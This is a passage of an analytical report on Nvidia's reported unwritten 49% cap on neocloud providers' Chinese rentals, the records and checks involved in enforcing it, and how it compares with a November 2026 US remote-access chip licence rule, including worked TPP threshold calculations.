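Renewals are harder to classify. Suppose that Chinese leases on 2,000 of the 7,000 chips expire, and the customers want to renew. If a renewal is a new contract, the cap on new leases applies to 6,000 chips: the 4,000 new ones and the 2,000 under renewal. Chinese customers may rent 49% of these, or 2,940. After renewing the old leases, the provider can offer Chinese companies only 940 of the new chips. If renewals count as existing agreements, it can offer them 1,960, which is 49% of the 4,000 new chips.

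The reports don't mention renewals. If the original lease lets the customer extend at a fixed price, the provider can reasonably argue that the extension is part of the existing agreement. That argument is much weaker if the two sides negotiate a new price, a new term or more chips. The distinction matters more as old leases run out, because a broad exemption for renewals could keep a provider's Chinese share high for years.

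If the cap covers the whole fleet and the provider has rented all 4,000 new chips to non-Chinese companies, renewing the contract for the 2,000 chips leaves the Chinese share at 50%. If the contract expires and those chips go to non-Chinese customers, the share falls to about 36%. If they stand idle instead, the share is about 42% of rented chips.

Losing a non-Chinese customer raises the Chinese share. Suppose a provider rents 4,500 chips to Chinese companies and 5,500 to others, so its Chinese share is 45%. If a US customer with 1,000 chips leaves and the provider cannot replace it at once, the Chinese share rises to 4,500 out of 9,000, or 50%. The provider is then over the 49% cap without having taken on any new Chinese business. It could have lost non-Chinese rentals of up to 816 chips and stayed under the cap.

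How serious this is depends on when Nvidia measures the Chinese share. If it checks only when a provider signs a lease or orders chips, the provider has time to find a replacement. If it averages the share over a year and the customer leaves at the end of September, the result is only about 46%. If it measures continuously, a provider close to 49% would need a safety margin at least as large as its biggest non-Chinese customer.

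### What records a provider needs

A provider cannot know which measure Nvidia's staff will use, so it needs records that support all plausible ones. Some of these records would come from outside its accounts department, since a spreadsheet of percentages would probably not satisfy an inspector who wants to see the servers. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had sent inspectors into the field and telephoned customers to check that their business was genuine.

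| What the provider has to show | Records |
|---|---|
| Place of registration | Company certificate for each customer |
| Headquarters | Chart of the customer's group up to the ultimate parent, with evidence of where the parent's management sits |
| Ownership | Shareholder register, with the owners behind any holding companies; major loans if the test includes financing |
| Location of users | Login records and a signed statement from the customer |
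| Customers behind a reseller | List of end users, and a contract term that lets the provider check it |
| New or existing business | Signed leases with dates, extension rights and later amendments |
| Share of revenue | Invoices by customer, reconciled with the company's accounts |
| Share of chips | Serial numbers, the location of each server and the customer renting it |
| Share of computing power | The same list, with the model and TPP of each chip |
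| Share of hours used | Usage logs by customer |

Login records are weak evidence by themselves, because a user in Shanghai can connect through a server in Singapore. If a provider rents out whole machines, its usage logs may show only that they are switched on, and a customer may object to closer monitoring of its work.

The most practical method is to keep one list with a row for each lease. Each row would record the customer, its ultimate parent and headquarters, the signing date, the data centre, the number and model of chips, and the monthly rent. The provider could then calculate its share by chips, revenue or computing power, for new leases or all leases, and for one site or the whole company. It should also save a dated copy each month, because a current list cannot show what the share was when the provider signed a disputed lease.

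## How Nvidia passes on the cap and checks compliance

No published account follows an order under the cap from start to finish. Separate reports cover sales conversations, the vetting of buyers, the allocation of chips and the checks after delivery. Most of these reports are about smuggling or scarce supply, so the checks they describe may exist for those reasons, even if they could also help Nvidia enforce the cap.

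### The sales conversation

According to Stan, Nvidia's sales force and regional teams pass on the cap, and InternetUA reports that they also monitor compliance. If so, the people checking a partner's Chinese share also have an interest in selling to it. A salesperson who reports that a large customer is at 55% may lose an order, and so has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest figure. The Information's report that Nvidia did not apply the guidance rigidly would be consistent with this, but equally consistent with a decision by senior managers.

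A neocloud that orders through a seller may deal mostly with the seller's staff and hear about the cap from them. One such seller is International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that opened a hub in Malaysia in 2026, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). By late November some sellers also had stricter conditions of their own, so a buyer told to limit its Chinese business would need to ask whether the condition came from Nvidia or the seller.

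### What the buyer has to show

#### The August 2026 vetting of Asian buyers

Buyers in Asia first have to get onto Nvidia's approved list. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported in August 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia's staff visit customers' data centres, verify contracts and interview end users. More than half of Nvidia's previous Asian customers failed these checks at the first attempt. The checks are meant to ensure that buyers are genuine businesses and not shell companies set up to forward GPUs and servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

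A site visit can show whether the buyer has a building with enough power and cooling for the chips it wants, and whether the chips from earlier orders are still in the racks. Contracts show whether anyone has agreed to pay for the capacity. Nvidia can interview the end users to find out whether they exist and know about the contracts in their names.

The visit is of little use for measuring a Chinese share, because a server rented to a Shanghai developer looks like any other. Contracts are much more useful, because Nvidia's staff could calculate the share by chips or by revenue if they saw every lease. From a sample, they would learn only that a provider had Chinese customers, not how much of its business came from them. Interviews could reveal that a Singapore reseller was renting for a company in Hangzhou, which a contract might not show.

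Nvidia offered to let companies that failed its vetting reapply after making changes, which suggests that some of them had correctable faults and were not just shell companies. One of those changes might have been reducing their share of Chinese business. The timing allows this, because Nvidia reportedly communicated the cap over the months before November. But neither The Standard nor Tom's Hardware mentions a limit on Chinese business in connection with the vetting.

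Jensen Huang's public comments at the time were about export controls, not a limit on renting. In May 2026, after Taiwan began acting against chip smuggling, he told reporters, "We insist our partners are compliant," according to Tom's Hardware.

#### Customer lists before allocation

Approval makes a company eligible to buy chips but does not guarantee that it will get them. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported in late November that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. Faisal's article is a second-hand account on a small news site, so the exact terms may differ.

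Such a list would contain most of what Nvidia needs to apply the cap to an order. Suppose a neocloud asks for 8,000 chips for three named customers: 3,000 for a US software company, 3,500 for the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou group, and 1,500 for a Malaysian bank. The headquarters test counts the subsidiary as Chinese, so the Chinese share of the order is 3,500 ÷ 8,000, or about 44%. Nvidia could approve the order or ask for changes before shipping any chips.

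The result is only a forecast. If the bank cancels after delivery and the Hangzhou group's subsidiary takes the bank's chips, the share rises to 5,000 ÷ 8,000, or about 63%. Nvidia would not see the change unless it asked for the list again. If the list named only the customers for the new order, it would leave out older leases, and without prices Nvidia could not use it to calculate a share of revenue. If Nvidia does use these lists for the cap, it is probably counting chips, as in CNBC's version.

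Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want the lists. A developer that needs 5,000 chips may ask three neoclouds for quotes, and each may then order 5,000 from Nvidia, for a total of 15,000. With customer names and quantities, Nvidia could spot the duplicate orders and avoid building chips that nobody will rent.

Faisal presents the requirement as part of a crackdown driven by export controls. He also mentions a 50% limit like the one in CNBC's account, but does not report that Nvidia uses the lists to enforce it. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* opens by placing allocation in a commercial context, amid growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027. Export controls and fear of a glut could both be reasons for the lists, but the second would explain them even if there were no cap.

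Of the available reports, Radar Digital's comes closest to connecting the cap with a request for customers' names. It relays The Information's earlier report of questions about end users alongside the 51% guidance. The list requirement may be a more formal version of those questions, though Faisal does not connect the two.

### Who decides the allocation

Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information. Faisal says Huang treats allocation as a personal decision. The regional team that tells a partner about the cap may therefore not make the final decision on whether the partner gets its chips. A salesperson's assurance that 52% is close enough would do little to protect the partner if someone at headquarters later disagreed.

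Huang has repeatedly presented Nvidia's allocation of chips as fair. On an earnings call in February 2024, he tried to assure listeners that the company was even-handed. Fortune (2024) explained that he needed to do so because customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD, a rival chip designer. On a podcast in July 2025, he dismissed concerns about favouritism among the technology companies competing for chips, according to Benzinga's *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips*.

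The cap makes that promise harder to judge. Two providers could place identical orders on the same day and receive different quantities because one has more Chinese customers. Nvidia could defend this as fair if it measured every provider the same way and told them all how. Because the rule is spoken, outsiders cannot check whether Nvidia does either of these things.

Nvidia still has control over providers that buy through a server maker. The reported late-November halt to server shipments to four South-East Asian countries suggests that Nvidia can influence where its manufacturing partners send finished machines. But a provider that Nvidia has refused might still get chips second-hand. Faisal reports that thousands of B300s bought for data centres with Chinese renters reached the resale market after the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote access rule.

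### Why a spoken condition can bind

A partner that wants more chips has to order them from Nvidia or one of its sellers, and it normally has no contractual right to delivery until one of them accepts the order. Before then, Nvidia can decline the order, delay it by a few months or offer fewer chips, without having to accuse the partner of a breach or prove what its salesperson said. Once an order with a fixed delivery date has been accepted, Nvidia would need grounds in the contract to withhold the chips.

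A delivery delay alone can cost a provider more than it would earn by exceeding the cap. Faisal gives the rental price of a B300 in late November as $7.19 an hour. Suppose a provider could exceed the cap by renting 500 idle B300s to a Chinese company for a year. It would earn 500 × 8,760 hours × $7.19, or about $31m. If Nvidia then delivered the provider's next 4,000 chips three months late, the provider would lose 4,000 × 2,160 hours × $7.19, or about $62m, assuming it could have rented them all at once. It might recover some of this later, since the chips would be three months newer than if they had arrived on time, but rents tend to fall as better chips arrive.

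A provider over the cap might never learn whether its chips were late as a punishment, because deliveries slip for many reasons when supply is short. This uncertainty probably makes cautious partners comply more strictly than Nvidia asks. But a provider that has filled its data centre and plans no more orders has much less to fear, however much of its business is Chinese.

#### How scarce the chips are

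Nvidia's hold over its customers was very strong in 2024. Huang told a conference that year that delivery of Nvidia's products "directly affects" customers' revenues. Fortune (2024) put the company's market share at 90% and wrote that even Microsoft, Google and Amazon had no realistic alternative.

The evidence from November 2026 is mixed. Faisal writes that demand still exceeded supply, but also reports that the rental price of a B300 had fallen by about 7% in a month. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026), Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for major cloud providers, some of which were looking elsewhere. Nvidia meanwhile expected an "avalanche" of chip wafers and memory. Tangermann also relays unconfirmed speculation that Nvidia kept its chips artificially scarce.

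If a glut arrives in 2027, the cap will be harder to maintain because Nvidia enforces it only through allocation. A partner that could get chips quickly from AMD or second-hand would have less reason to turn away a Chinese tenant. Nvidia would also lose more by refusing an order, because it might not find another buyer for the chips.

#### Loans and guarantees

Some neoclouds depend on Nvidia for money as well as chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed potential commitments of up to $32bn to buy from neoclouds. These take effect only if the operator secures financing, deploys the infrastructure and wins Nvidia's approval. The need for approval gives Nvidia another way to put pressure on a partner that would still work if chips became plentiful.

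Nvidia went further with a financing programme it announced on 1 July 2026. It extended credit to cloud companies buying its chips, promised to rent back capacity they could not resell, and took a share of what the chips earned, according to The Next Web (2026). Nvidia paused some of these deals in August, after its staff raised antitrust concerns and partners objected to the conditions, but said the model was still in place.

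That account doesn't connect the programme with the cap, but the two could affect each other. Taking a share of a neocloud's revenue gives Nvidia good reason to inspect its accounts, which could show how much Chinese customers pay. Nvidia's promise to rent back capacity might also reduce the revenue a neocloud loses by complying with the cap. If a neocloud turned away a Chinese customer and found no replacement, Nvidia might have to rent the chips itself, unless the terms excluded capacity left unused for that reason.

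### Checks after delivery

#### Reclaiming chips

Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule, according to Faisal's account of The Information's report. A provider that finished its data centre on time and then rented 70% of it to Chinese companies would not meet that condition.

The phrase "meant for" suggests that Nvidia reassigns chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse, before anyone installs them. Faisal does not explain whether the buyer has already paid by then or what it gets back. His article does not describe Nvidia removing working chips from a provider's racks, which would be much more drastic.

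Still, the power could make the cap more effective. A neocloud whose building is two months late would need Nvidia to tolerate the delay, so it would have little leverage in a dispute over its share of Chinese business.

#### Location tracking and inspections

On 30 November Nvidia announced in writing a wider compliance programme to oversee how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia tool. According to Caixin's *英伟达要求新云公司追踪芯片位置 合规官将向黄仁勋汇报* (2026), the tool helps customers verify the identity and location of their chips during a BIS audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location from data that servers send about themselves and from how long messages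 take to travel.

The timing method relies on the speed of a signal in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a message from a known server within that time, it is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Cable detours and equipment delays make the estimate rougher. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Johor Bahru from Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait.

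Better location accuracy would not help much with the cap, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Johor without moving them, and a location tool would detect nothing wrong. At most, the tool could confirm how many chips a provider has, which is the denominator in one version of the Chinese share. Voltgrid News reported on 30 November that Nvidia had also given no start date for the requirement.

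Nvidia will also send inspectors to data centres, again to stop chips from being diverted illegally, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Inspectors could ask for leases and customer records, but Udinmwen links the visits to diversion, not to a limit on renting.

Earlier controls left large gaps even in preventing diversion. A missing server leaves an empty space in a rack, so diversion is easier to detect than a change of tenant, which leaves no physical trace. Yet *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Many of these may have arrived before the 2026 vetting, so the figure does not show how well that vetting works.

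### Which checks have a reported link to the cap

| Check | Reported purpose | Reported link to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by sales and regional teams | Compliance with the cap | Direct, but only in InternetUA |
| Providers' own tracking of their Chinese share | Compliance with the cap | Direct, in Tom's Hardware |
| Questions about end users | Not specified | Loose: Radar Digital relays them alongside the 51% guidance |
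| Site visits, contract checks and interviews in Asia | Finding shell companies and smugglers | None |
| Lists of customers and their capacity needs | Deciding who gets chips | None, though Faisal mentions a 50% limit in the same article |
| Reclaiming chips | Dealing with late data centres | None |
| Fleet Intelligence | Preventing smuggling and diversion | None |
| Inspections after delivery | Preventing diversion | None |

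The checks directly linked to the cap are the vaguest. InternetUA does not explain what the sales teams look at, and Tom's Hardware describes a calculation that providers make themselves. The detailed checks were all reported to have another purpose. Of these, the customer lists would be the easiest to use for checking compliance with the cap, because they contain names and quantities.

Martin reports that Nvidia plans to implement the remote access rule for GPU servers worldwide, which will require information about who rents them. Nvidia could then use that information to check the 49% limit with little extra work.

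### Penalties

None of the accounts of the cap describes Nvidia punishing a partner for exceeding it. The only reported consequence is the refusal to sell that CNBC describes. Faisal repeats this condition without giving a source, but he cites CNBC in the next sentence, so his article is probably not separate confirmation.

A refusal to sell would affect only future orders. No report mentions Nvidia fining a partner, canceling an accepted order or removing installed chips for breaching the cap. Some companies have lost their place on the approved list, but for failing the August vetting, not for breaching the cap. Nvidia may still have enforced the cap by allocating a partner fewer chips or allocating them later, which might never become public. A partner that suspected this would have good reason to keep quiet if it hoped to buy more chips.

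### The case for and against an unwritten rule

Because the cap is unwritten, Nvidia could move the threshold, or excuse a good customer whose Chinese business reached 55%, without amending a contract or explaining the exception to other customers. When the remote access rule took effect sixteen days after the Financial Times report, Nvidia had no published policy to withdraw or reconcile with the rule.

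Nvidia could also more safely decline to confirm or deny the cap when nobody had a document showing it.

The accounts of the cap quote no lawyer or official on why Nvidia did not put it in writing. Nvidia staff raised antitrust concerns in August, but those were about the financing programme, so they are not evidence that Nvidia had a legal motive for leaving the cap unwritten.

The arrangement has a drawback for Nvidia too, because a company under pressure from Washington would normally want to show what it had done, and a conversation is poor evidence. Nvidia was evidently willing to put compliance measures in writing when it wanted credit for them, as it did with its programme of 30 November. Dille (2026) notes in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that Nvidia published the programme just as Huang was due to testify before Congress. Caixin reports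 that a compliance officer will answer to Huang, and Nvidia has also announced a standing board committee to oversee export control compliance.

Some vagueness helps partners. If a provider goes over 49% because a US customer has left, a regional manager may be willing to wait, whereas a written rule might require a refusal.

The disadvantages are greater, because Nvidia decides what the rule means after the partner has acted on it. Different regional teams could give different answers to two providers with identical books. Companies that failed the August vetting could at least make changes and reapply. No account describes a similar procedure for the cap, or anyone a partner could appeal to.

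A partner also cannot prove that it complies. Suppose a neocloud with a 45% Chinese share wants a loan to build a second data centre. The bank will want to know whether Nvidia is likely to supply the chips, but the neocloud cannot show it a policy or a certificate of compliance, and its own calculation may use the wrong measure. The bank may then charge more for the loan or ask for a much lower Chinese share, which would make the cap stricter in practice than Nvidia's reported 49%.

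A partner can reduce the problem by writing to its Nvidia contact after the conversation with its understanding of the threshold and the measure, and asking for corrections. Nvidia may not reply, and its silence would not bind it to the partner's version. But the partner would have a dated record of the rule it was trying to follow, which it could show to a lender or the next regional manager.

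## How the cap compares with the US licence rule of November 2026

Sixteen days after the Financial Times reported the cap, the US remote access rule began to cover some of the same rentals. The cap limits the Chinese share of a provider's business, whereas the US rule concerns the amount of computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, regardless of how much it supplies to others. A large provider can therefore need a US licence even if its Chinese share is well under 49%, while a small one with a share far above 49% might not need one.

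The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. BIS's announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

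### What needs a licence

The central provision, 15 CFR § 744.24, requires a supplier to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that belong to Macau or a Country Group D:5 country under the headquarters test. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP.

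According to Morrison Foerster, the new control covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list, the computers in entry 4A090, and related products, software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has its own line in entry 3A090.

The Bureau of Industry and Security text covers data centres "wherever located". The list of countries under US arms embargoes only determines which customers count. Johnson misreads the restrictions as applying to data centres in those countries.

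### The threshold in chips

To convert 12,000,000 TPP into a number of chips, a provider needs the official formula from the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula and Nvidia's data sheets both count this as two operations, so a provider can multiply the data-sheet figure by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The figure must be for "dense" calculations. Data sheets often give a higher "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros.

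Nvidia's data sheet lists the main server version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so a total TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s.

The B300's rated speed depends on the machine it is in. Nvidia's specifications work out to about 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for each chip in an eight-chip server, and about 15,000 trillion for each chip in the 72-chip rack sold as the GB300 NVL72.

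| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Most chips that stay within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (main server version) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |
| B300 in a 72-chip rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so its limit is also 757. A provider that mistakenly used the B300's 8-bit speed would get a TPP of only 36,000 to 40,000 and conclude that it could rent out at least 300 B300s.

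These are small numbers for a commercial data centre. Three full GB300 racks, which contain 216 chips, exceed the threshold. ByteDance reportedly has access to 36,000 chips through Aolani Cloud. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, they would total about 570 million TPP, more than 47 times the threshold if they are all in one data centre.

As chips improve, it also takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s in one data centre uses about 7.9 million TPP. If the provider replaces them with 500 B300s, the figure rises to at least 27 million and the arrangement needs a licence, even though the Chinese share of the provider's chips has not changed.

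### What a supplier has to know

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A server maker that ships 1,000 B300s to a provider in Osaka would therefore be unwise to avoid asking about the provider's tenants, especially if the press has already named a Chinese tenant.

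Nvidia's own checks make it harder for the company to claim it did not know who would use its chips. In the earlier example of a neocloud's customer list, 3,500 of the 8,000 chips on order were for the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou group, a 44% share that is within the cap. But once Nvidia has read the list, it knows that a group headquartered in China will use 3,500 chips. That is more than four times the threshold if they are H100s and at least fifteen times if they are B300s. Even a provider's assurance that it is "only at 45%" could give Nvidia the knowledge that triggers the rule, if Nvidia also knows how many chips the provider has and where they are.

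### Whose computing power counts

The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a Shanghai developer that rents through a Singapore reseller counts the same as one that signs its own lease. Johnson notes that Country Group D:5 contains more than 20 countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Customers from all of them count towards the threshold, whereas the cap reportedly concerns only Chinese customers.

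It is less clear whether a provider has to add up the computing power its customers use. In the preamble, BIS refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" with a covered headquarters, but also to significant volumes for "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 B300s in the same building, none of them uses more than 6 million TPP, but together they use at least 16.2 million. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if the customers are counted together, and a careful provider would assume that they are.

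#### Linked data centres

A provider must also count its sites together if they are "linked data centers", which share work and data closely enough to operate as one, however far apart they are. Suppose a provider rents 150 B300s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. Each site alone supplies at most 9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the three run as one system, they supply at least 24.3 million.

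A provider could stay under the threshold by keeping its sites separate, but its chips would then be less useful for training. A developer that needs 450 chips to train one model gets much less from three groups of 150 that cannot work on it together.

#### Later changes of tenant

A provider may buy chips for one customer and later rent them to another. Under the US regulations, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a transfer can happen even if nobody moves or sells a server. If a Malaysian bank stops renting 500 B300s and a Shanghai developer rents them instead, the data centre's owner or operator may need a licence for the transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this rule applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

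According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small amount of controlled US content, even when the chips are already inside a foreign-made machine.

### Recommender systems and licence review

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS exempts them because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

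The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, but it would not cover a chatbot trained on the same chips. A provider that rents a whole cluster to such a customer may be unable to tell which kind of work is running, so it would probably want a written commitment and a way to check it. No similar exemption appears in any account of Nvidia's cap, so chips used only for recommendations would presumably count towards the 49%.

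BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling H200s to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For example, it would decide on the facts whether a supplier could equip a Malaysian provider to rent H200s to such a subsidiary. One possible reason is that a provider can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back a chip from its owner.

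### The deadline for existing services

A data centre that was supplying computing power above the threshold before BIS published the rule has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says a provider that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS would cut off the provider's supply of chips, though other penalties are possible.

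According to Johnson, the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but under the BIS text they apply to data centres that already provide the service. Morrison Foerster describes a separate, conditional 30-day allowance for chips that were in transit when the rule took effect.

The provider has to "obtain" a licence within the 90 days, so an application still pending with BIS may not be enough. A provider with a long lease to a Chinese company would do well to apply early and check whether the lease lets it suspend service if the licence does not arrive.

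The treatment of existing agreements is one of the biggest differences between the cap and the rule. Nvidia reportedly did not apply the cap to existing agreements, but under the rule, a five-year lease that a provider signed with a Chinese developer in 2025 needs a licence by February if it exceeds the threshold.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites key issues for companies to raise. But the comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline for existing services, which leaves BIS little time to change either one before that deadline.

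### The separate licence for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The US licence rule has no threshold. If a Malaysian company wanted 50 B300s for a data centre with only Malaysian customers, its supplier would still need a licence, even though the company would have a Chinese share of zero and be far below 12,000,000 TPP.

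Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the transactions are reported. Stan says the US companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor does the reporting. A US company's subsidiary would be wise to agree with its supplier on who will file.

The exemption covers only this country-based requirement. Suppose a US cloud company orders 1,000 B300s for a data centre in Johor and plans to rent 400 of them to a developer in Shanghai. It still needs a licence because of the tenant, even though the location doesn't require one.

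Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so some providers outside the five named countries will also need a licence, no matter who their customers are.

### One provider, two tests

The table below applies the cap and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold to four invented providers. Each has one data centre in Japan, which avoids the five-country requirement, and none of the Chinese customers uses the chips for recommender systems. The Chinese share is measured in chips, and the TPP range covers both versions of the B300.

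| Provider | B300s | Rented to Chinese companies | Chinese share | TPP for Chinese companies | Nvidia's cap | US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5.4m to 6m | Within | Below |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 21.6m to 24m | Within | Above: licence needed |
| C | 200 | 150 | 75% | 8.1m to 9m | Over | Below |
| D | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 37.8m to 42m | Over | Above: licence needed |

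Provider B could truthfully tell Nvidia that it complies with the cap but would still need a licence. Provider C needs no licence for its Chinese rentals, but Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips.

Which limit a provider reaches first depends on its size. For the faster version of the B300, the two limits meet at about 408 chips, because 49% of that is just under 200, the most the legal threshold allows. For the slower version, they meet at about 453 chips. As it takes on Chinese customers, a provider with a single site smaller than that reaches the cap first, while a larger one reaches the legal threshold first. With 10,000 chips, a provider reaches the threshold when its Chinese share is about 2%. For most large data centres, the cap is therefore the looser limit unless BIS grants a licence.

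A provider can also break the cap by losing a non-Chinese customer. If Provider B loses a US tenant with 200 chips and cannot replace it, the Chinese share of its rented chips rises from 40% to 50%, which breaks the cap but does not change its position under US law.

#### No protection from meeting the cap

Nvidia cannot waive a federal licence requirement, and BIS has not adopted 49% as a safe level. Provider B therefore could not justify its lack of a licence by showing BIS that it met Nvidia's condition. The records it used to show this might even hurt its case, because they would also show that it knew how many chips its Chinese customers were using.

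A licence does not guarantee supply from Nvidia either. BIS could license all of Provider D's Chinese rentals, and Nvidia could still decline the provider's next order because 70% exceeds the 49% cap. Nvidia might well be more flexible with a provider whose customers the US government had reviewed, but it has not announced a policy on this.

The legal penalties are also much harsher than Nvidia's reported refusal to sell more chips. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1m and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving US goods, which would cut it off from other US suppliers as well as Nvidia.

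The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

| | Nvidia's cap | Remote access licence (§ 744.24) | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Nvidia | Treasury Department and National Security Council, for BIS | Same |
| Legal force | Spoken condition of sale | Federal regulation | Federal regulation |
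| Measure | Chinese share of business; unit unclear | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from Group D:5 or Macau | No threshold |
| Scope | Worldwide, apparently across the whole provider | Worldwide, for each data centre or linked group | Chips going to or within the five countries |
| Test for customers | Not reported | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | None |
| Existing contracts | Reportedly exempt | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 | Covers new shipments and transfers |
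| Exceptions | None known, apart from existing contracts | Commercial recommender systems | US-headquartered companies, with reporting |
| Penalties | Refusal to sell, in CNBC's account | Fines, prison or loss of access to US goods | Same |

### The dispute over earlier data centres

BIS says US law already required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" Chinese companies. If that is right, and if the requirement covers chips for data centres that rent to those companies, some deliveries before 19 November 2026 may have been illegal. A licence that a provider gets by February would not excuse any earlier violation.

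Morrison Foerster expects companies could contest that reading, and BIS's own record provides good grounds for doing so. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing grid or cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that no export occurred if a foreign customer used a program on a US server but could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley concludes that before the new rule US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

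On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign companies' remote use of controlled items. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a gap that many perceived in BIS's powers helped the bill pass the House. The effort to close this "cloud loophole" suggests that large rentals to Chinese companies did not already need a licence, but it isn't proof, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

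The argument for BIS rests on the difference between supplying computing capacity and shipping the chips that provide it. The 2009 opinion concerned computing capacity. It did not necessarily settle whether shipping the chips required a licence if the supplier knew they were meant for a Chinese company. The new rule relies on the same distinction. It requires a licence to export or transfer chips but does not treat every remote session as an export, which is why Wiley finds that it narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

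BIS can also argue that its headquarters test is not new. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) dates the test to November 2023, when it first appeared in § 744.23 of the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another section, and BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still in force. But that history concerns companies that received chips, not those that rented them.

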